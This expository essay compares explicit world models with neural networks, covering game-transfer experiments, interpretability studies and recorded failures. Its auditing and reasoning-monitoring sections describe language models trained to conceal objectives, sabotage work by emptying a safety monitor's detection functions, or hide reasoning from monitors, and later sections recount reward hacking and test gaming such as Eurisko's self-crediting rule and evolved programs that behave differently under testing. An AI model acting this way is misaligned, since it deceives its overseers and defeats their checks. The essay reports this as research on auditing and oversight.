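Poor performance in an altered game may only mean that the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier. They used HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games by editing the console's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), showed that agents can learn the altered games if they train on them.

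About 130 people practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. People did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 of 15 games, and worse in two. The neural networks had trained on 200 million frames of the originals, and most did much worse on most of the altered versions. Even the most robust network, IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, though its average score in a larger set of tests stayed above that of expert human players.

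Changes of colour hardly affected the agents that received a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. One type of object-based agent, which chooses its moves with a readable decision tree, lost less than 30% of its score in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses for every object-based agent.

These agents have a rule for which move to make in each situation, but no model of what will happen next. A readable rule for dodging cars is of little use when the cars aren't moving, whereas a planner with an accurate model could predict that the road would stay clear. This agrees with the Breakout results, in which object data improved some of A3C's scores but left it far behind the Schema Network. These results suggest that much of the advantage comes from predicting and planning, and less from readable inputs, although neither experiment isolated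 the effect of predicting and planning.

Blüml and colleagues describe the losses as evidence that the agents learned misaligned behaviour, such as watching the opponent's paddle in Pong instead of the ball. That explanation is plausible, but a fall in score doesn't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or is merely confused. Even their clearest example about goals is ambiguous. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother who is supposed to rescue her joey, but the trained agents prefer to fight monkeys. The game awards points for punching monkeys, so the agents may be pursuing the score they were trained to maximise.

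### A door that opens and closes

Program-writing systems such as WorldCoder need symbols as input. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes CGWM, a system that starts from images. A neural network turns each image into named facts, such as whether there is a wall in a particular square. Logical rules then predict the next set of facts. For example, an agent that moves right will be in the next square unless there is a wall there.

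People wrote all the rules, so only the image-reading network had to learn. It learned from the rules and a few yes-or-no labels for each recorded run, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. Under one rule, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the square to its right is a wall. The network could satisfy this rule by predicting that there was no agent anywhere. The researchers closed this loophole by letting each such rule correct only the network's predictions about walls, not those about the agent.

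The experiments compared CGWM with LeWorldModel, the neural world model that plans in a space of learned vectors. LeWorldModel received a reward signal at every frame and a fresh image every five actions, while CGWM had to plan up to 40 actions from a single image. But LeWorldModel received none of the rules.

The main test was a game with two rooms, in which the agent presses a button to open a door and avoids lava on the way to its goal. Both systems solved nearly every instance of an easy version without the button, door or lava. With the button and door added, CGWM still solved most instances, while LeWorldModel solved 37.8%. In a layout with three times as much lava, CGWM again solved most instances and LeWorldModel rarely reached the goal. Neither system received new information for the lava test, so the result is fair evidence that CGWM can transfer to new layouts when it starts with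 complete rules.

The most striking result came from a door that opened and closed at every step, crushing anyone caught in it. The researchers replaced CGWM's rules with ones that described this door, while LeWorldModel received neither the rules nor any retraining. CGWM solved 94.9% of these instances and LeWorldModel 7.2%. With its old rules, CGWM would have planned for a door that stayed open. The result therefore shows how easily people can update an explicit model once they know what has changed.

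A simple readout of LeWorldModel's internal state, trained on correct labels, identified the objects in single images about as well as CGWM did, so poor perception wasn't the main cause of LeWorldModel's failures. Its errors grew as it predicted further ahead, and it almost never succeeded when the shortest solution took more than 15 actions.

### Games that are new to the player

Neural networks have improved enormously since the Breakout experiments. ARC-AGI-3 is a demanding recent test of how well they handle unfamiliar rules. It consists of small visual games without instructions, so the player has to discover how each game works and how to win. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for official scores, and 55 private ones for competitions (*Schema*, 2026).

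The score gives later levels more weight and rewards efficient play. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. Suppose a game has three levels, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. An agent that matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3 scores (1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 25%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The brittleness of the game-playing networks of 2017 to 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how current frontier models handle new games of this kind.

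Scores depend heavily on how much information a model can keep between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, wrote while playing games. The model invented a compact notation for each game to record positions, rules and planned moves, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". A neural network had thus written something close to an explicit world model. But at the same reasoning setting, its score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when it could keep its internal reasoning between moves as well as its notes. ARC Prize can't see that reasoning, so someone who read only the notes could miss much of the information the model used.

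Systems that write and test programs also score at or near 100% on the public games, which are easier and which developers can study in advance. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports a system that used Claude Opus 5 to clear all 183 levels, scoring 99.9 with 43% of the actions in the human baseline. It recorded 742 concepts as code and withdrew 143 of them as it revised its models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which tries to falsify its world model before planning with it, at 100% for $2,986. A third system, Kepler, also has a perfect score. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), its developer reported another perfect run that was invalid because of a source-code leak.

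High scores for such systems don't show that the explicit model is responsible. Rodionov tested whether it is by giving the same coding agent four sets of instructions. All four versions could run Python. The table shows their average scores on the public games, with two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

| What the agent had to maintain | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
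|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the game in words | 34.16 | 40.67 | 58.85 | 72.51 |
| Words and a program that simulates the game | 33.54 | 44.72 | 51.16 | 69.70 |
| The same, with regular simplification | 30.60 | 53.10 | 58.35 | 73.09 |
| The same, with checks against all recorded play | 39.16 | 53.72 | 65.64 | 74.78 |

Requiring a program made little consistent difference, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. A stronger model or more reasoning usually mattered more. The version with checks always scored highest, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the version that used words alone. With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the scores were 98.77 with checks and 95.97 with words alone, and both versions finished every level. Rodionov ran each version only once per game, so the small differences could be due to chance.

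This is weak evidence that explicit models improve transfer in a capable agent. It is more encouraging about their drawbacks, because here a program that people could inspect and test needed extra computation but performed no worse.

ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Transfer of the intended goal

The Schema Network, EMPA and CGWM all transferred their skill to new layouts better than the neural networks they were compared with, though each started with knowledge supplied by its designers. None of these experiments measured whether a structured agent avoids goal misgeneralisation. CGWM did not have to learn its goal because a person wrote it as a formula. This protects it from the misgeneralisation seen in CoinRun as long as its network still recognises the goal in new images. EMPA and players of ARC-AGI-3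 work out how to win each new game, and completing a level confirms that they were right. The CoinRun agent had to act on a goal from training without any such confirmation.

A direct test would train both kinds of agent with the coin always on the right, without telling either one the goal, and then move the coin. The explicit learner might still infer the wrong goal. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the training rewards equally well, so even 100,000 levels would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. If the second goal's description were three bits shorter, a prior that favours short programs would make that goal eight times as probable as the first, or 89% against 11%.

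The advantage would be that the learner still had both goals on its list, so it could ask which one people meant or collect the coin on its way to the end. A planner like EMPA's, which uses only the most probable description, would lose this advantage. An explicit model may not be the only way to get it. The 2023 rerun of CoinRun also tested an agent called ACE, which kept learning in the new levels without receiving rewards there. ACE went back for coins in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck.

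### How explicit models fail

An explicit model can lack a concept that matters. Apart from ordinary movement, EMPA's language can describe only changes that happen when two objects touch. However long it played, EMPA could not correctly describe a trap that springs when the player comes within three squares. Similarly, the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 didn't allow for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

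A model can also assign complete certainty to a wrong rule. EMPA assumes that touching a type of object always has the same effect. If a floor panel gave way one time in twenty, EMPA would rule out the danger entirely after one safe crossing. Tsividis and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover effects that happen only sometimes, which would mean it needed more evidence before ruling out a danger.

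Checking a program against past experience doesn't prevent this, because a wrong rule may fit everything seen so far. In one of Rodionov's runs, the agent with checks scored 4.76 on a game where the version that used words scored 90.56. Rodionov attributes this to tunnel vision. Language models make similar mistakes without writing programs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they often understood what an action did locally but formed a wrong idea of the whole game from it.

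A planner can make the effect of a model's errors worse because it tends to pick the options the model overrates. Suppose every route through a building takes ten minutes, and a robot's model misjudges each one by a random amount, typically about a minute. If the planner compares ten routes and picks the one that looks fastest, the predicted time will be about 8.5 minutes. If it compares a thousand, the prediction will be about 6.8 minutes. The chosen route still takes ten minutes, so the wider search has made the prediction less accurate. If the model were estimating the risk of hitting someone, the robot would tend to choose routes whose danger the model had underestimated.

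Shortcuts in the planner's calculations can cause the same problem even if the rules are correct. The Schema Network first quickly estimates which rewards are possible. If a reward requires an object to be in two places at once, and the object could move to either one, the estimate can wrongly count that reward as achievable. Kansky and colleagues therefore had the planner trace a complete sequence of causes before it acted.

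That check finds contradictions within a plan, but not false rules. To find those, the agent has to compare its predictions with what happens. Rodionov's version with checks included a program that carries out one action at a time and abandons the plan as soon as a prediction fails, although the instructions never mentioned such a program. This limits the damage from a wrong rule to a single step, which is usually enough in a game, but a robot that steps into a closing door can be crushed before it abandons its plan.

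## Experiments on finding faults by inspection

Someone who reads a robot's rules may find a false one before the robot acts on it. For oversight, people must also be able to correct the fault without causing a new one. Researchers have tested both steps on a small explicit agent that plays video games.

### A Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that play Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. The agents must choose every move using concepts that people can name. Engineers call this design a concept bottleneck because information can reach the decision only through the labelled concepts.

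An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position and colour. Human-written formulas then calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to pick moves from these numbers, and an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree. The tree does not model what will happen next, so this experiment tests readable rules rather than a readable world model.

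The agent scored 17.2 out of a possible 21, compared with 14.6 for a human player. When the researchers followed one of its decisions through the tree, they found that the decision depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the paddle and the ball are 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers, which may have made the paddle a more reliable guide.

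To confirm the fault, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary neural networks. The fault had been harder to see in the networks. A common tool for showing which parts of an image influence a network's decision had highlighted both paddles and the ball, as expected for a sensible player. Hiding the opponent would have exposed the fault without anyone reading a tree, but someone would have needed a reason to try it.

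To correct the fault, the researchers simply deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It could then play whether or not the opponent was visible, and it scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the correction did not measurably reduce its performance. An ordinary network with the same amount of training scored 16.4.

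Other corrections worked less well. In Boxing, the agent's score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 after the researchers removed inputs they considered unimportant. In Skiing, they added a reward based on the skier's distance from the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between the flags. They also had to reward speed, which raised the agent's average score from −23,004 to −6,530, still below the human score of −4,336. The readable concepts made new rewards easy to write, but someone still had to notice that the first reward was wrong.

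The agents also had a lot of help with perception, because their object lists came almost without error from the game console's memory. When the researchers hid 5% of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels, only the results in Kangaroo got noticeably worse, but they ran this test on the neural version of the agent, before converting it into a tree. The concepts also can't describe a maze, which an agent would need to do to play Ms. Pac-Man. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a follow-up in which the agent's components learn to detect objects without labelled examples.

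### Information that a label doesn't mention

The label "opponent's paddle" was accurate, unlike the wrongly named variables in Wentworth's argument. But the ball's height could be inferred almost exactly from the labeled number, and the agent used the number to track the ball. A correct label can therefore hide what a concept contributes to a decision. Researchers call this problem leakage.

Leakage can undo a correction. Suppose a building's owners don't want the delivery robot to treat elderly tenants differently, so they delete the variable for age. If 80% of ground-floor tenants are elderly, compared with 10% on other floors, the floor number still contains much of the deleted information. The owners would have to check every remaining variable for what it reveals about age.

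Training can also create leakage. A concept is often a score between 0 and 1, and designers may train the network that produces the scores together with the part that chooses actions. The network could then learn to output 0.69 for a locked door and 0.71 for a locked door with a dog behind it. A person would read both scores as "probably locked", but the part that chooses actions could learn to use the difference to detect the dog. Rounding each score to yes or no would remove most of this hidden information, although a combination of several concepts could still carry some of it.

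Delfosse and colleagues avoid this second kind of leakage by keeping the object extractor separate from the training that improves the agent's score. They also leave out the extra channel that some other designs use to pass unlabelled information straight to the part that chooses actions. Neither choice prevents the first kind, as the Pong agent shows.

The same question arises when researchers use concepts to interpret ordinary networks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant in two parts. One part compresses a network's internal activity into a short list of concepts, and the other answers people's questions using only that list. The second part might still learn to use information in a concept that its description leaves out.

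### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Delfosse and colleagues inspected an agent they had designed themselves. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people benefit from a readable model they did not build, using four preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added a fixed amount for each feature, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

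Some participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half could see the model's formula and half saw only its predictions. The models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, and their own price estimates were no better. Everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

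The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of how unusual the layout is.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected them less |
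| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected them less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected them less without the warning, with no clear difference when they got it |

The most likely explanation is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. The warning and the earlier estimate both drew attention back to the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight amounts were the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

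However, the researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its formula, which assigned a value to bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. They designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. The formula therefore helped them find a fault, even though it hindered participants who were trying to price apartments. The participants were members of the public, paid between $1 and $2.50 for a short online task, and they used only one kind of model. The results are good evidence against showing every user the formula by default, but weak evidence about professional inspectors with time to study a system.

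### Audits of networks with hidden behaviour

A large language model is harder to read than a two-feature formula, so researchers test auditing methods on models with known faults. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on an AI investigator that tried the same task. The investigator could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools that read the model's internal activity. A single run succeeded 13% of the time. Runs often failed because the investigator fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

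*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and further training made it less likely to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines a version and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right.

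| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that steers internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and the best tool that reads or changes internal activity | 44% |
| Chat and a helper that gets the model to continue many raw texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat and an introspection adapter | 59% |

The third and fifth figures come from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. To train one, the researchers made about 600 versions of the same base model with known behaviours. They report 53% for the next best method, but the adapter's lead would be very small compared with the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for raw text.

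Reading internal activity sometimes made a large difference. One group of models criticised proposed laws on AI. In one version of these models, the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A tool that breaks internal activity into labelled features raised this to 8 of 16, because it revealed features related to regulation. With a model trained to answer questions about internal activity, the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. But prompting tools did at least as well, with 15 of 16.

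Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had created the hidden behaviour. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model that develops a bad goal during ordinary training. The test is also lenient, because every model has a planted behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses. It therefore reveals little about how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model.

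In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless models without this training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, and a human researcher then had two hours to study the results. The researcher correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs.

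The AI auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations but left this evidence out of its overall summaries. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. This result is encouraging for audits that include a person, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, and one wrote of its "actual hidden goal".

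More recent methods have produced high success rates on selected models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method, which retrains a small part of a model, worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that clearly showed their hidden behaviour when given suitable prompts. This screening makes the experiment cleaner, but a real auditor wouldn't know which models to exclude.

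Finding some bad behaviour is also easier than finding the goal behind it. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a copy of the model from the 2025 game. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 trained behaviours but never the objective that connected them, pleasing the scoring system. The adapter may also produce false confessions. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* found in preliminary tests that supplying the first words of the model's answer could make the model misreport its behaviour almost every time.

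Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in two ordinary language models, with 8 and 27 billion weights, and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. One model misstated the range of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When they changed the names of the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names were misleading, and the model had relied on them instead of working through the arithmetic.

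Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. They gave the agent three tools for reading the model's internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For one tool, the connection was explicit in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

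So auditors can find the cause of a fault in a network without reading its internals, for about $1 to $2 per investigation in this study. But they have to notice the odd behaviour first. In a decision tree, a person can look for a suspicious rule before it has affected any decision.

### Written reasoning as a substitute for a readable model

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can monitor this text for signs of a bad plan. The saboteur that mentioned its hidden goal did so in its written reasoning. Monitoring this text requires no access to the model's weights, and it works on models far too large for anyone to inspect weight by weight.

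Monitoring works only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the answer. Researchers often test this by putting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to an exam question. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the hint mattered, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Work from April 2025, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that reasoning models don't always report their reasoning accurately. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary conversations without planted hints.

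Other results are more reassuring. In March 2025, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its reasoning and found no loss of performance. Paraphrasing should have destroyed any secret code in the exact wording, so a model that relied on one should have performed worse. In October 2025, its researchers tried to train models to reason about harmful tasks without a monitor noticing, but failed when the monitor saw both the reasoning and the final output. Models more capable than those of 2025 may be better at hiding their reasoning.

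Training can make explanations more faithful, but improvements in tests with hints may not carry over to other situations. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hase and Potts in which one method gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. This improved the models' predictions for new kinds of prompt, including prompts with hints. Training them to explain their behaviour in words gave mixed results.

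An explicit planner doesn't have this particular problem, because an inspector can read the scores the planner compared. Those scores may rest on a false belief, but they are the real reason for the choice.

### Human review of code written by AI

Language models can now write world models as code. People can read this code in principle, but whether they do depends on how much of it there is and how much time reviewers have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

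The company reached its target after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes, and the total number had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI reviewer examined the change | about 19% | about 84% |

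The total number of changes tripled while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, so roughly nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The share fell because there was too much code to review, whether or not AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely to get a human review as the others, and they received slightly more comments.

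The study didn't measure how many faults reviewers found. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But these measures miss hidden defects, serious incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. A false rule in a world model could fit all the recorded data, so nobody would have a reason to reverse it.

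A direct test would plant known faults in code and count how many the reviewers found. Based on the existing figures, human comments could identify at most about 21 of every 100 faults, assuming that faults were spread evenly over the changes and that reviewers found every fault in the changes they commented on. The earlier limit would have been 39. The automated reviewers might find many of the rest, but the study didn't test this either.

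The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and set a public target, so it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor wrote. People reviewed the smallest share of changes from contributors the researchers call fleet operators, and that share fell from about 50% to below 30%.

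These findings weaken the case for explicit models that machines write and revise quickly. People can check readable code, but a company under pressure may approve it unread. Machine-checked proofs could replace some of this review, but only for properties that someone has stated formally. Designers could also limit how often a model changes, or require human review of the few variables that its goals refer to.

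### How large the inspected systems were

Differences in size and in the skill of the inspectors make it hard to compare these results.

| System | Size | Who inspected it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature price model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | 3 numbers | Members of the public |
| Pong agent (Delfosse and colleagues) | A tree made from a network with two layers of 64 units | The researchers who built it |
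| Company's code (He and colleagues) | 6.5 million lines | Professional developers and AI reviewers |
| Language models with natural faults (Karvonen and colleagues) | 8 and 27 billion weights | AI agents |
| AuditBench models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 70 billion weights | An AI agent |

The successful inspection of an explicit agent involved a tiny system whose concepts the inspectors had chosen. Byrnes imagined a 5-million-line program that nobody could understand. The company's code is slightly larger than that, and its developers maintain it. But people built it part by part for chosen purposes, as they did the Unity engine, so it is weak evidence about programs that a learning algorithm finds in raw data.

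None of the larger studies planted the same fault in an explicit system and in a network of similar ability. The Pong experiment comes closest, because both agents relied on the opponent's paddle and played about equally well. Reading the explicit agent's tree revealed the fault, while the standard tool for explaining the network made its play look sensible. This result clearly favors the explicit agent, but Pong is a very simple game.

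## Recorded failures of explicit systems and of neural networks

In the auditing experiments, researchers usually knew there was a fault to find, whereas recorded failures come from systems that their builders expected to work. These records can show that explicit systems are capable of reward hacking or misreading a situation, and how much work it took to find the cause, but not whether explicit systems fail more or less often than neural networks. Companies have deployed very few structured agents, so few incident reports would involve them even if they were dangerous. People also tend to record the failures that surprise them. For example, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about evolved programs and simulated creatures, chosen from researchers' 90 replies to a request for surprises.

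### A rule that took credit for discoveries

Eurisko was a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s to discover new ideas, including new heuristics, his term for rules of thumb for making discoveries. It contained no neural network. It stored each concept as a record with named slots, and the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes two of them. The Worth slot scored how useful the concept had been, up to 1,000, and the My Creator slot recorded who or what had created it. At first every My Creator slot contained Lenat's name, but over time more and more of them contained the names of Eurisko's own heuristics.

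Lenat had Eurisko design fleets for a science-fiction war game called Traveller. It ran simulated battles overnight and adjusted its scores, lowering the Worth of a weapon called Energy Gun from 500 to 100, for example. Lenat checked the program in the morning and occasionally removed errors or unpromising heuristics. Eurisko's fleet then won a competition against human players.

Heuristics had a Worth too, and Eurisko used the valuable ones more often. H59, one of the first heuristics it created, quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth. Lenat's team examined H59 but couldn't see at first what made it so good. When they monitored it as it ran, they found that whenever the system made a valuable discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. An article on the forum LessWrong compares heuristics like this one to viruses.

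Eurisko, a fully symbolic program with a readable credit slot and a readable score, hacked its own reward. The readable format helped the team diagnose the problem, because they could watch a named rule, H59, and its effects in a named slot. Once they understood the rule, they could describe the fault in a sentence. But reading the rule wasn't enough to reveal this, even for the people who had designed its language, because the effect of writing a name in a slot depended on how the rest of Eurisko used that slot.

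The fault was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics could change any of its code, including any safeguard against cheating. The team eventually put a small part of the code in a protected layer that the heuristics couldn't modify, which is a simple defence against reward tampering.

### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It makes random changes to a program, counts how many tests each version passes, and makes new versions from the best ones. The repairs are ordinary code that a programmer can read. Lehman and colleagues describe three occasions when GenProg got excellent scores without repairing anything.

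One faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. In another project, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One version deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then got perfect scores. In a third, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

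The researchers noticed the deleted files when perfect scores suddenly appeared, and they inspected the programs by hand and found them still broken. In all three cases, better tests or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to real repairs. The sorting tests, for instance, also had to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, which is an easy condition to add once somebody has seen the empty list.

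The same trick could work on a world model that a computer writes as code, because a program that predicts nothing will pass a test that only penalises wrong predictions.

World models that people write can have loopholes too, and a search for high scores is good at finding them. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with a well-tested formula for the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which is impossible but got an excellent score. After the physicists corrected the formula, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

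In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied so much force to the braking cable that its value exceeded the largest number the simulator could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, although the same force would have torn a real plane apart.

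These explicit models failed in exactly the setting that supporters of structured agents propose, with a written model, a written score and a search for the best plan. The failures did little harm because the search stayed inside the computer. People could also find and correct the faulty line of code, although the carbon project suggests that correcting one line may lead the search to the next fault.

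Evolved programs can behave differently when they are being tested. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system moved each new mutant to a separate test environment, measured its copying speed, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received them. When Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment, the programs evolved to perform the tasks that raised their copying speed only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by comparing each program's speed with that of its ancestors while it ran in the normal environment.

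### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

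The car's software had separate parts for recognising objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's movements. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the NTSB (quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*). The investigation summary *Blind Spot* and Smart Cities Dive give more of the sequence.

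| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changed the object's class several times, including between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 1.5 | Treated it as a stationary obstacle partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Had identified it as a moving bicycle on a collision course, and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | Alerted the safety driver that the car was slowing down |

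At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres a second, so the system detected Herzberg from roughly 100 metres away but recognised the emergency at about 21 metres. A car braking hard from that speed on a dry road needs about 23 metres to stop. Uber's developers had also disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because those functions behaved erratically.

The lost four seconds were partly due to how the modules worked together. A tracker needs at least two positions to estimate how fast something is moving. Whenever the object's class changed, the system reset its tracking history, so it kept treating a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new object. Each module's behaviour is defensible on its own, since a classifier should revise its labels as more data arrive, and the past movements of a supposed vehicle might be a bad guide to where a bicycle will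 go. Together, the modules discarded the most important fact about her, that she was moving into the car's path.

A probabilistic model could have kept that fact. Suppose it had assigned a 40% probability to "vehicle", 35% to "bicycle" and 25% to "other". The object's positions over the last few seconds would have been the same under all three hypotheses, so the model could have revised these percentages without changing its estimate of the object's speed. The crash is therefore much stronger evidence against modules that pass on a single label and discard the rest than against explicit models that keep track of their uncertainty.

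The software's rule for predicting pedestrians' paths also didn't account for people crossing the road away from a crossing, so even a correct label of "pedestrian" might have produced the wrong predicted path. Uncertainty over classes wouldn't have fixed this model misspecification, which remained in the system even though engineers could have read the rule at any time.

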